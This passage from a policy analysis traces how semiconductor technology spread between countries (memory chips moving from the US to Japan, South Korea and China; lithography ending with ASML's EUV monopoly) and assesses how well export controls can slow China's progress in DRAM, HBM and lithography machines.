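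The size of the purchase also matters. Many of the military uses that Goodman and colleagues examined needed one machine costing about a million dollars, or a roomful of workstations that a university might already own. Training one of the largest AI models takes many thousands of processors, and a building and power supply large enough for them, which are difficult to hide. Running a finished model can take far fewer processors. By the Stanford test, a control on AI chips could therefore limit how many large models a country can train, even if it failed to stop an army from using a small model to analyse images.

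The source of the lower bound has probably changed too. In the 1990s, the American computers whose export could not be controlled were faster than anything the target countries could build, so American sales set the bound. Smuggling, permitted exports and rented computing can still raise the bound for AI. But if the United States and its allies restrict those, the bound will depend mainly on how many good processors Chinese factories can make.

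## Memory chips: from the United States to Japan, South Korea and China

American firms lost control of supercomputing power while keeping their lead in the processors behind it, but in memory chips they lost production as well. American companies dominated computer memory in the early 1970s, Japanese companies had replaced them by the mid-1980s, and South Korean companies took the lead in the 1990s. Memory also fits Vernon's description of a mature product better than other chips do. *The Semiconductor Industry's Role in the Net World Order* (Linden, Brown and Appleyard, 2003) points out that a buyer can replace one maker's memory chip with another's of the same specification, whereas other chips often suit only one application or even one customer. In the 1990s, memory makers in every region depended less on domestic customers than other chipmakers did.

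The United States did not try to prevent this transfer, and American companies helped it considerably. The history of memory chips is therefore evidence of how fast chipmaking spreads when the leader shares what it knows, which is probably near its maximum speed.

### Licences and the first transistors

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T held the patents but published its methods, sold licences widely and invited other companies to visit. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, describe this as a bet that the telephone business would gain more from other firms' improvements than it gave up in revenue. American antitrust policy also encouraged open licensing.

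In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton measured how quickly semiconductor technology spread between countries. For each major device, from the first transistors to early integrated circuits, he counted the years from the first commercial production anywhere in the world to the first in Britain, France, Germany or Japan. The average lag in these countries was roughly two to three years. McNicol (1974), in *Book Reviews*, considered the book's focus on diffusion across borders its main novelty.

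Commercial production is a much stricter test than a working sample. Three British laboratories reproduced Bell's transistor within six weeks of the announcement in 1948, but no British factory made transistors for sale until 1952, a year after American factories started. By then Bell had explained the manufacturing methods to its licensees at a symposium. The lag was longer for silicon transistors, which could withstand more heat than the earlier germanium ones but were harder to make. Texas Instruments began selling them in 1954, and British production began in 1958.

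Tilton's measure does not account for who owned the factory. The first company to make transistors in Britain, Standard Telephones and Cables, belonged to the American firm ITT, and Texas Instruments made silicon transistors at its own plant in Bedford. Yoffie (1993), in *Foreign Direct Investment in Semiconductors*, notes that many American chip firms invested aggressively abroad from early on. A short imitation lag could therefore mean that an American company had opened a branch, as in Vernon's middle stage, rather than that a foreign company had learned to make the device independently. Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, addressed this by recording when each firm, American or British, first sold a given innovation in Britain, covering 20 innovations and more than 70 firms.

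New companies, often starting with people from Bell, spread the technology inside the United States. Gordon Teal worked on silicon crystals at Bell, then moved in 1952 to Texas Instruments, which sold its first silicon transistor two years later. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left Bell to found his own company, and in 1957 eight of his staff left to start Fairchild's semiconductor business. The number of American transistor makers rose from 8 in 1952 to 37 in 1961. Tilton gave these newcomers much of the credit for how quickly American industry took up each device.

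In Japan, the government decided which companies could import technology. According to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) guaranteed payment to foreign licensors, which reassured Western firms that had never heard of the Japanese buyer. MITI also forced changes in the Japanese side's favour in 40 per cent of the agreements companies submitted. Sony acquired patents from AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary and released a transistor radio in August 1955, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

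Japan had become the world's largest transistor producer by 1960, according to the museum's *Industry Trends in the 1960s*. But American firms were about to start selling integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, and Japanese firms had to begin learning again. Japan had caught up in one product but was still behind the frontier. Even in 1980, Japanese chip output was only about 35 per cent of American output, according to *Contributions of the Electronic Semiconductor Technology to the U.S. and Some Other Economies* (Boretsky, 1981). Boretsky counted 19 pivotal innovations in semiconductors, 18 of which had come from the United States.

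### How Japan took over DRAM

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the standard working memory of computers. It holds the data that a processor is using and loses them when the power goes off. In the early decades the industry named each generation after the number of bits on a chip, from 1K (about a thousand) to 4K, 16K and so on. Langlois and Steinmueller give the highest share that each country's companies reached in each generation:

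| Generation | Japanese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 5% | 95% |
| 4K | 17% | 83% |
| 16K | 41% | 59% |
| 64K | 71% | 29% |
| 256K | 92% | 8% |
| 1M | 96% | 4% |
| 4M | 98% | 2% |

These figures exclude the many chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use. Since each pair adds up to 100, they also seem to exclude South Korean companies, which were already selling DRAM by the later generations. They still show an almost complete reversal in about twenty years.

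The Japanese companies' opportunity came with the 16K chip in 1976. A recession had delayed American investment, and the three leading producers ran into manufacturing trouble. By mid-1979 sixteen companies were making DRAM, and the Japanese ones had 42 per cent of the market. For the 64K chip, Japanese firms chose a cautious design that they could make by scaling up their existing process. American firms attempted new designs and new processes at the same time, and several had difficulty producing the chip. The Japanese firms therefore gained experience earlier, and their costs fell sooner.

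Japanese chipmakers could also keep investing in bad years because they were divisions of large electrical companies, which could pay for a new factory out of their other businesses. Most of their American rivals made little except chips and depended on outside investors. The Japanese state also contributed through two research programmes. One, run by the national telephone company from 1975 to 1981, cost about $180 million. MITI's better-known programme ran from 1976 to 1980 and cost about $330 million, of which $130 million was subsidy.

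MITI's programme probably helped the companies more by paying for their own research than by organising it. Langlois and Steinmueller report that only 15 to 20 per cent of the budget went to joint work. The companies had strongly opposed the programme's famous joint laboratory, which governments elsewhere later imitated, and accepted it to get the subsidies. Much of the research concerned printing circuits with electron beams or X-rays, neither of which replaced light.

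Another Japanese advantage arose by chance. In the early 1970s nearly half of the integrated circuits sold in Japan went into desktop calculators, so Japanese firms learned to make CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power. American firms preferred a cheaper type, NMOS, for their early memory chips. By 1983–84 CMOS had become cheaper, and much of what American firms had learned about NMOS was obsolete. This resembles the situation Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon describe, in which a leader's experience with the old method keeps it from adopting a better one.

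In 1985 DRAM prices collapsed during a recession in the American industry. All but two of the American companies that sold DRAM on the open market left the business. The exceptions were Texas Instruments, which made its DRAM in Japan, and Micron, which made it in Idaho. Texas Instruments sold its DRAM business in 1998, leaving Micron as the only American producer.

The United States kept its position in chips as a whole after losing memory. Intel, which had left DRAM, became the world's largest chip supplier in 1992 by selling microprocessors. By the end of the 1990s American firms had almost half of the sales of the top 40 chip companies, against about 30 per cent for Japanese firms. Linden and colleagues add that without Intel the American share would have been nearly flat after 1990. Branstetter (2024), in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*,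 attributes the wider recovery of American technology firms to moving production to Asia and spending the savings on new products, with the help of software engineers from abroad. In terms of Krugman's model, the United States lost an old product to imitation but kept inventing new ones.

### South Korea overtakes Japan

South Korea started much further behind than Japan had. In the late 1970s, when its government named semiconductors a strategic product, income per head was $459, about the same as in Guatemala. The government protected the home market, set up an industrial estate for chip and computer makers, and founded a public research institute that worked with the large conglomerates. It also paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s.

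The conglomerates got their technology mainly from the United States. Samsung licensed its 64K DRAM design from Micron. Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 alliances between Korean chipmakers and foreign companies from 1983 to 1985. The three main Korean firms also each bought American companies, gaining engineers as well as technology. Japanese firms shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors. Withholding technology did not protect them for long, because Korean firms could get what they needed from Japan's American rivals.

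Trade policy probably helped Samsung as well. In 1986 the Reagan administration, alarmed by American chipmakers' losses, reached an agreement with Japan that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. This made it harder for Japanese firms to deter newcomers by selling cheaply, just as Samsung was expanding.

Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade South Korea had overtaken Japan, and its firms were no longer copying others. *Sticky Spots on Slippery Slopes* (Rasiah, Yap and Yap, 2015) names Samsung as the company that set the technological frontier in memory, as TSMC did in logic chips. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year. In early 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix together had about 70 per cent of world DRAM revenue, and Micron had about a quarter.

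DRAM production therefore spread to new countries while the number of important producers fell, from sixteen companies in 1979 to three. One reason is that buyers see little difference between different makers' chips, so firms compete on price and a firm with higher costs has nothing else to offer. The market is also very unstable. According to Linden and colleagues, DRAM's share of all semiconductor revenue rose from 8 per cent in 1987 to more than 28 per cent in 1995, then fell to about 14 per cent in 1999. A company has to keep building factories through the bad years to have chips to sell in the good ones, and few can afford to.

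The United States kept some control over memory chip sales after it lost production. If it had relied on its own factories to deny memory to an adversary, it would have lost that power by 1985. But production moved to two American allies, whose factories still use American equipment. Washington could therefore restrict sales of South Korean high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, almost forty years after most American firms had stopped making DRAM, though it now needs South Korea's cooperation.

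### How much chipmakers learn from one another

Leadership in memory could not have changed hands so often if each company had learned only from its own production. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured how much companies learned from their own production and from each other's. They used quarterly company data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Since companies keep their costs secret, Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how the companies compete.

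They found that a company's costs fell by about 20 per cent each time its experience doubled. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another company's making one. Its experience was therefore roughly

experience = own past output + ⅓ × other companies' past output

The second term can easily be larger than the first, because the rest of the world makes far more chips than any one company does. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of some generation. A leader that made 40 million has the equivalent of 40 + 20 = 60 million chips' experience. A newcomer that made only 1 million has the equivalent of 1 + 33 = 34 million. At a 20 per cent learning rate, the newcomer's costs are about 20 per cent higher than the leader's. If companies learned only from their own output, the newcomer's costs would be 3.3 times as high. A government can subsidise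 a firm through a 20 per cent cost gap, but costs 3.3 times as high would deter almost anyone.

Irwin and Klenow also found that companies learned as much from foreign firms as from firms in their own country. Japanese companies learned no faster than others, so Japan's success must have had other causes, such as heavier investment and an earlier start. They found that learning carried over from one generation of DRAM to the next in only two of the seven generations, so each new generation gave followers another chance to compete on nearly equal terms.

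Goldberg and colleagues applied a similar model to foundries, using data from 2004 to 2019. They estimate learning of around 22 per cent and again find strong spillovers across borders. Their estimate of learning is much lower when they leave these spillovers out. But they also find that a foundry's experience with one technology lowers its costs in others. For example, TSMC's long experience with older chips has made it easier for the company to produce the newest ones.

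If this difference between the two studies is real, followers should find it harder to catch up in logic chips than they did in memory. The comparison calls for caution because the foundry data record only the country where a chip was made, so the model treats each country as a single firm. Apparent learning from foreign producers may also come from better machines that every foundry can buy. This distinction matters for export controls because a government can block the sale of a machine but can do little about an idea that is already circulating.

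Goldberg and colleagues stress that spillovers depend on what companies choose to share. Customers and equipment suppliers work with manufacturers in several countries and pass on what they learn from one to another, and engineers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Firms and governments can cut a country off from all three channels. Goldberg and colleagues find no country other than the United States that built a semiconductor industry without substantial foreign technology.

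By their estimates, China's subsidies have not been unusually large for the size of its market, though they warn that Chinese support is especially hard to measure. They think China fell behind Japan, South Korea and Taiwan mainly because it had worse access to foreign technology. Those three were American allies, and until the 2010s China also bought too few chips for domestic use to demand technology in exchange for access to its market. Its bargaining position has since improved, but export controls now prevent many foreign companies from making that trade.

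### Why memory did not move to the cheapest countries

Vernon expected standardised products to eventually be made where labour is cheap. Rasiah and Yap (2019), in *How much of Raymond Vernon's product cycle thesis is still relevant today*, tested this on integrated circuits and found that it mostly did not happen. Multinational chip companies kept their most advanced research and their wafer fabrication in places with strong research centres and skilled people. When they moved advanced research abroad, they chose countries with plenty of scientists and engineers, such as Japan, Germany and Israel. They considered the least developed countries unsuitable for manufacturing chips.

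For the 2015 study, Rasiah and colleagues drew on interviews with 24 multinationals, including Samsung, Intel and TSMC, to explain what companies look for at each stage. For assembly and testing, the companies wanted good basic infrastructure, many literate workers and freedom from tariffs. For wafer fabrication, they also needed many engineers and an uninterrupted power supply, and they regarded government grants towards the cost of the factory as critical. Companies had assembled chips in the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia for many years, but those countries had not moved on to more demanding work.

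Vernon's theory therefore describes assembly fairly well but fabrication badly. The process for making even a standard memory chip changes every few years, so production never becomes routine enough to move to wherever wages are lowest. South Korea was poor when it entered the industry, but it was spending heavily to train engineers and build research institutes. Few countries can take over a step such as DRAM production, but China is clearly one of them.

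### CXMT and ordinary DRAM

China's main DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was founded in Hefei in 2016, and the city government helped finance it. CXMT started from the technology of Qimonda, a German memory company that had gone bankrupt in 2009, and acquired a large archive of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired engineers with experience at foreign chipmakers. Samsung had drawn on much the same sources of knowledge, but Qimonda, unlike Samsung's foreign partner, no longer existed and so could not object to the use of its technology.

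DDR4 and DDR5 are the most recent industry standards for memory chips in ordinary computers. CXMT began producing DDR4 in 2019, about five years after the leading companies. Its DDR5 chips went on sale around the end of 2024, about four years after SK Hynix introduced the first ones. The imitation lag was slightly shorter for DDR5, but two products are too few to establish a trend. Release dates also don't measure yield, and CXMT's costs were probably higher than its rivals'.

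The American export controls of October 2022 restricted equipment for making DRAM at 18 nm or below. CXMT still advanced by one generation, to DDR5 chips of roughly the 16 nm class, probably because it already owned many imported machines. The next steps may be harder, because Samsung and SK Hynix use EUV lithography for their newest DRAM and CXMT cannot buy EUV machines.

CXMT had around 5 per cent of world DRAM sales in 2025, about the same share as Japanese companies had in the 1K generation. Those companies had open access to American equipment and a large domestic electronics industry to supply. CXMT has a similar home market but only partial access to American equipment. The memory shortage of 2026 has made it easier for a high-cost producer to sell at a profit, much as the price floor of 1986 did for Samsung.

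### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors need, is a stack of DRAM chips connected through thousands of tiny vertical holes filled with metal. It can send the processor far more data per second than ordinary memory can. A firm that makes good DRAM still has to learn to thin the chips, drill and fill the holes, and bond the layers without damaging them or letting them overheat.

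Small weaknesses in this process quickly become expensive, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a probability p of surviving, then

share of good stacks = p^(number of layers)

If 99 per cent of stacks survive each step, a maker of 12-layer stacks ends up with 89 per cent good ones. If 95 per cent survive each step, it ends up with only 54 per cent, and it also loses the good chips in the failed stacks. A follower that is slightly worse at each step can therefore have much higher costs for the finished product.

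China is further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than in ordinary DRAM. Samsung began mass production of the second generation, HBM2, in 2016, and CXMT reportedly reached that stage in 2024, eight years later. SK Hynix started producing HBM3 in 2022. CXMT was reportedly sending HBM3 samples to customers in late 2025 and planned volume production for 2026. By then the leading companies were already selling an improved version, HBM3E, and preparing HBM4. If CXMT kept to its plan, its lag in HBM3 would be about four years, half its lag in HBM2, but its customers would still be using memory two versions behind the best.

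Denying China ordinary DRAM would achieve less each year, because CXMT can already make chips good enough for most computers. HBM is a more useful chokepoint, because even a Chinese company with enough processors cannot build competitive AI systems without fast memory. CXMT makes HBM from the same wafers it could use for ordinary DRAM, so a shortage of good production equipment limits both.

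## Lithography machines: from several makers to one

DRAM production moved from country to country and ended up with three large companies, while only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use EUV light. American companies led the lithography industry in the 1970s, Nikon and Canon of Japan overtook them in the 1980s, and ASML overtook the Japanese companies around 2002. Leadership moved abroad twice, much as the product-cycle theory predicts. But the machines became harder to make with each generation, and companies dropped out faster than new ones arrived.

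### From American to Japanese machines

In 1973 the American company Perkin-Elmer introduced the Micralign, a machine that projected the circuit pattern onto the wafer. According to *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, IBM and Philips had tried and failed to build a projection machine a few years earlier, and the Micralign seemed almost impossible at the time. The stepper later replaced it for the finest patterns. A stepper exposes the wafer one small area at a time, which is slower but more precise. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, by Chuma and Aoshima, reports that another American company, GCA, had 90 per cent of the stepper market around 1980.

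Both companies lost their lead within a decade. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995) reports that the American share of all lithography sales fell from 62 per cent in 1982 to 21 per cent in 1989, while the market nearly tripled. A former GCA executive recalled that by 1980 Japanese customers found the company's main stepper slow, hard to operate and often out of order. GCA assumed that a machine good enough for American chipmakers would satisfy everyone else.

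Japan's joint chip research programme of 1976–1980 spent a quarter to a third of its money on American equipment, and officials wanted a domestic supplier. They encouraged Nikon to develop a stepper because the company already made fine microscope lenses and precise controls for telescopes. Neither Nikon nor Canon was a member, but the programme ordered a prototype from each. The payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of Canon's development costs. The programme's specifications were more valuable, because they showed what five large customers would buy.

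The table's figures come from Pieczulewski for 1982 and 1989, Chuma and Aoshima for 1995 to 2002, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?* for 2011. The 2011 figures count machines while the earliest count sales, so they are not strictly comparable.

| Year | Nikon | Canon | ASML | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 14% | 16% | – | 71% |
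| 1989 | 38% | 24% | 9% | 29% |
| 1995 | 45% | 29% | 14% | 12% |
| 2000 | 36% | 21% | 30% | 13% |
| First half of 2002 | 31% | 20% | 45% | 4% |
| 2011 | 28% | 15% | 57% | 0% |

### How ASML overtook Nikon and Canon

Philips and a Dutch equipment company founded ASML in 1984, and Philips considered closing it four years later. Hacker's *How ASML took over the world* dates the company's first commercial success to the PAS 5500 of 1991. ASML bought most parts from specialists and built the machine from separate modules, which engineers could replace quickly when something broke. Nikon's equivalent was more precise, but IBM chose ASML's partly because it would spend less time out of service.

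Chuma and Aoshima, who interviewed engineers at all three companies in 2000 and 2001, doubt that outsourcing or modular design was decisive. ASML, Philips and the German lens maker Zeiss worked together so closely that they were much like departments of one firm. Chuma and Aoshima think lithography was coming to depend more on science than on engineering, and that Nikon and Canon suffered because they did most of their research alone. They wrote before ASML made its largest gains, but later events fit their explanation.

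Around 2000 the industry needed to print finer patterns than its 193 nm light allowed. Nikon tried 157 nm light, but ordinary lens glass absorbed it, so Nikon had to make lenses from calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that cracked under heat. ASML followed the advice of Burn Lin, a TSMC researcher, to keep the 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer. This method, called immersion, sharpened the image enough to make the shorter wavelength unnecessary, and Nikon gave up on 157 nm in 2005. ASML had also introduced a machine that measured one wafer while printing another, and it could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon charged $30 million.

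ASML was a follower that overtook the leaders when the technology changed, as in the model of Brezis and colleagues. It had the best chipmakers in the world as customers and the best lens makers as suppliers. Export controls deny most of this help to Chinese toolmakers that might hope to overtake ASML in the same way.

### Why only ASML finished the EUV machine

Researchers outside ASML invented EUV lithography. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986 to an audience that hardly believed him. The same year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the American government, but reviewers replied that chips would never need such small features. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey (2024) describes how American national laboratories took up the idea anyway and Intel committed $200 million to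 it in 1992.

When budget cuts threatened the laboratories' work in 1996, Intel organised a consortium of chipmakers to pay for it. The consortium spent over $270 million in six years. Fear of Japanese competition kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML joined by promising to open an American research centre and to buy 55 per cent of the parts for machines sold in the United States from American suppliers, but nobody enforced the promise. The only other established toolmaker in the group was Silicon Valley Group, which had taken over Perkin-Elmer's lithography business. ASML bought the company in 2001. The EUV monopoly is therefore partly the result of an American decision about who could use American research.

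Most of the cost of developing EUV was still to come. ASML shipped its first test machines in 2006, but they were too slow and unreliable for commercial use. In 2012 it sold 23 per cent of itself to Intel, TSMC and Samsung to keep the work going. By one estimate that Hacker cites, the industry had put more than $20 billion into EUV by 2014 with no certainty of a return. Nikon wrote in its 2013 annual report that its EUV work had not gone as planned, and did not mention EUV in any later annual report.

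A second supplier of EUV machines would have struggled. ASML shipped its hundredth machine in 2020. At $120 million each, the low end of the prices Hacker gives, the first hundred would have brought in roughly $12 billion, well below what the industry had spent by 2014. Two companies would have had to split those sales while each paying for most of the same research.

ASML also has a hold over the suppliers a rival would need. It makes only about 15 per cent of an EUV machine itself. The German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors through a subsidiary that works only for ASML and in which ASML owns 24.9 per cent. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser, and its vice chairman has called Trumpf and ASML a "virtually merged company". In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American maker of the light source. In 2000 Cymer had supplied most of the lasers for Nikon's, Canon's and ASML's machines, so any of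 the three could buy a good light source. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML's contracts now bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

### How an EUV machine makes and uses its light

The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of that in the best DUV machines. No lamp or ordinary laser produces it at the power chipmakers need, so the machine makes it from tin:

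1. A generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. Each is about 30 micrometres across, less than the width of a human hair.
2. A laser pulse flattens each droplet as it falls. A second, stronger pulse turns the tin into a very hot plasma, which gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror collects the light, and further mirrors shape it and send it to the mask. The machine cannot use lenses, because glass absorbs EUV light, and the light has to travel through a vacuum because air absorbs it too.
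4. The mask, which carries the circuit pattern, reflects the light.
5. Another set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the photoresist on the wafer.
6. The stage that holds the wafer moves it to the next position, to within a nanometre, and the machine repeats the exposure.

Even a very good EUV mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections the share that remains is

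0.7^10 ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

A weak source therefore leaves almost no light to expose the wafer. Many experts believed EUV would never work because it was so hard to get enough power from the plasma, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*. Tin debris also coats the collecting mirror. ASML and TSMC engineers reduced this coating and made the mirror last longer by using droplets about half as large that produced the same amount of light.

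A laboratory can produce some EUV light without solving these problems. The hardest part to copy is probably the mirrors, which are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its bumps would be only millimetres high. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, Zeiss says the optical system of ASML's newest machine has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce, after 25 years of joint development. The source, mirrors and stages must then work together all day in a factory. An ASML engineer told the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, that SMEE could not reproduce ASML's machines even with the blueprints. ASML has an interest in saying so, but blueprints would not supply the kind of organisational knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe in weapons.

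The American firm xLight and a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing are trying to avoid the tin plasma by producing EUV light with particle accelerators. Other Chinese researchers use an electric discharge, which is simpler and cheaper. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* points out that one EUV machine with such a source went to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011, and that ASML chose the more powerful laser method because it makes production cheaper. An electron beam could write the pattern without EUV light, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that it is too slow for mass production because it cannot print a whole pattern at once.

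### Printing fine patterns with older machines

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k depends on the mask, the photoresist and the process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines. With k at 0.3, an immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35 prints lines about 43 nm wide, which is fine enough for the 28 nm node. At the same k, a standard EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33 prints lines about 12 nm wide.

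Chipmakers can print lines closer together with an immersion machine by splitting the pattern across several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. They expose and etch every second line, recoat the wafer, shift the pattern slightly and print the lines in between. In another version, they print one set of lines, deposit a thin film on their sides and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one printed. TSMC began 7 nm production with multipatterning in 2018, before it used EUV machines, and SMIC now makes 7 nm chips with imported immersion machines.

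Every extra round of patterning adds work and another chance of error. The new lines have to fall exactly between the old ones, and a small misalignment can ruin the chip. Hacker writes that EUV replaces three or four rounds with one at the 7 nm node, and that making 5 nm chips without it might take as many as a hundred steps.

Multipatterning also takes more machine time, since a layer that needs four exposures occupies a machine about four times as long. A factory then needs twenty immersion machines to match five using single exposures. A country without EUV machines therefore needs more immersion machines to make the same number of advanced chips, much as a buyer of weaker AI processors needs more memory and packaging. So controls on immersion machines matter even though Chinese companies already know how to use them.

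### Controls on the machines since 2019

Nikkei Asia first reported that American pressure had stopped the shipment of an EUV machine to SMIC in 2019. No EUV machine has legally entered China since. The three governments then extended their controls to older machines:

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands, under American pressure | Blocks the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC |
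| October 2022 | United States | Requires licences for equipment going to advanced Chinese factories, and for Americans who service equipment there |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Extends American licensing to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for advanced factories |
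| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | Adds 24 more types of equipment |

These rules left China with many machines. AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. In 2024, Chinese companies bought €8.92 billion of equipment from ASML, 41 per cent of its system sales, partly to stockpile before the rules tightened further. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that American rules barred particular Chinese companies from buying advanced DUV machines, while other buyers in China could still get them. China's share of ASML's net sales had fallen to about 16 per cent by the first half of 2026.

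Machines already in China still need spare parts, software and engineers. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) describes proposed US legislation that would cut SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Huawei off from ASML's sales and servicing. The MATCH Act, which left committee on 22 April 2026, covers servicing and technical help as well as new exports, so it would let the US government reduce the output of factories that bought their machines years ago.

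Unlike the mining company in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a toolmaker keeps some power as long as its machines need maintenance. But withholding maintenance would give Chinese chipmakers their best reason yet to accept inferior domestic machines.

### Chinese immersion machines in 2026

Reports of Chinese lithography breakthroughs often leave unclear how far a machine has progressed. A prototype shows that a method works, and a factory trial shows that a customer can run wafers through the machine, but commercial production requires it to print enough good wafers, at a low enough cost, month after month. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has never sold it commercially. An equipment executive told Nikkei Asia of seeing an SMEE machine that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's factory.

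China's immersion machines reached chip factories in September 2025, when SMIC began testing one made by Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei, according to ChinaTechNews. Production began in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that had brought together teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. By 30 July it had delivered the first five, and they were entering trials at the 28 nm node, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

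ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 169. If ASML and Aishengna both met their plans, Chinese output would rise from 4 per cent of ASML's to 12 per cent. The source quoted in The Straits Times said that Aishengna's machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts added that mass production depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

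Foreign suppliers also keep some power over these machines. ChinaTechNews reports that some critical parts come from Japan. James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese companies make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist for immersion lithography. A Chinese factory that replaced ASML's machine could therefore still depend on Japan for photoresist.

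Forecasts of when Chinese immersion machines will matter differ by several years. AI Futures Project estimated in June 2026 that machines capable of 7 nm production would reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. It used ASML's history in two ways:

- ASML shipped its first DUV machine of an early type in 1991, and TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 27 years later. SMEE sold its first machine of that type in 2011, which gives 2038. Counting instead from the first DUV research machine in 1988 and SMEE's foundation in 2002 gives 2032.
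- Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembled ASML's machines of about 2007. ASML needed another 8 years to build a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC needed 11 to put such machines into production. That gives 2033 to 2036.

The start of production is compatible with this forecast, although ChinaTechNews presented it as an embarrassment. AI Futures Project was forecasting when China would make 7 nm chips in commercial quantities, and had already noted that Yuliangsheng was aiming to mass-produce a 28 nm machine as early as 2027. However, the forecast is based on the experience of one company, ASML, which had nobody to copy. Chinese engineers know which methods worked, can take apart ASML's machines and have hired some of its former staff, but their suppliers are far less experienced than ASML's. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines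 between 2028 and 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

### Chinese EUV prototypes

China's EUV machines are still at the prototype stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project had built one from parts of older ASML machines and components that intermediaries had bought second-hand. It could produce EUV light but no working chips. People in the project said building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. AI Futures Project compares the prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which puts China about 17 to 19 years behind ASML at that stage.

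In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source in Shanghai. Like ASML's sources, it uses a laser and tin plasma, and its laser is 1,000 watts. The company says the source produces more than 15 watts and that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026) and is now working towards 1,000 watts (Shilov, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, 2026). With the same mirrors and photoresist, each exposure would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts as at 250. Langdao's source has run continuously for more than 100 hours, but a chip factory operates all year.

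Exhibition staff told visitors that mass production of the light source was three to five years away, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). Even if they are right, China would still need the mirrors, stages and software to go with it.

Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Korean experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need to show results and attract new money. UBS also expects no viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. Judging by patents on light sources and lasers, it places China roughly where ASML was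 in 2004, though patents are a weak guide to how well a complete machine would work.

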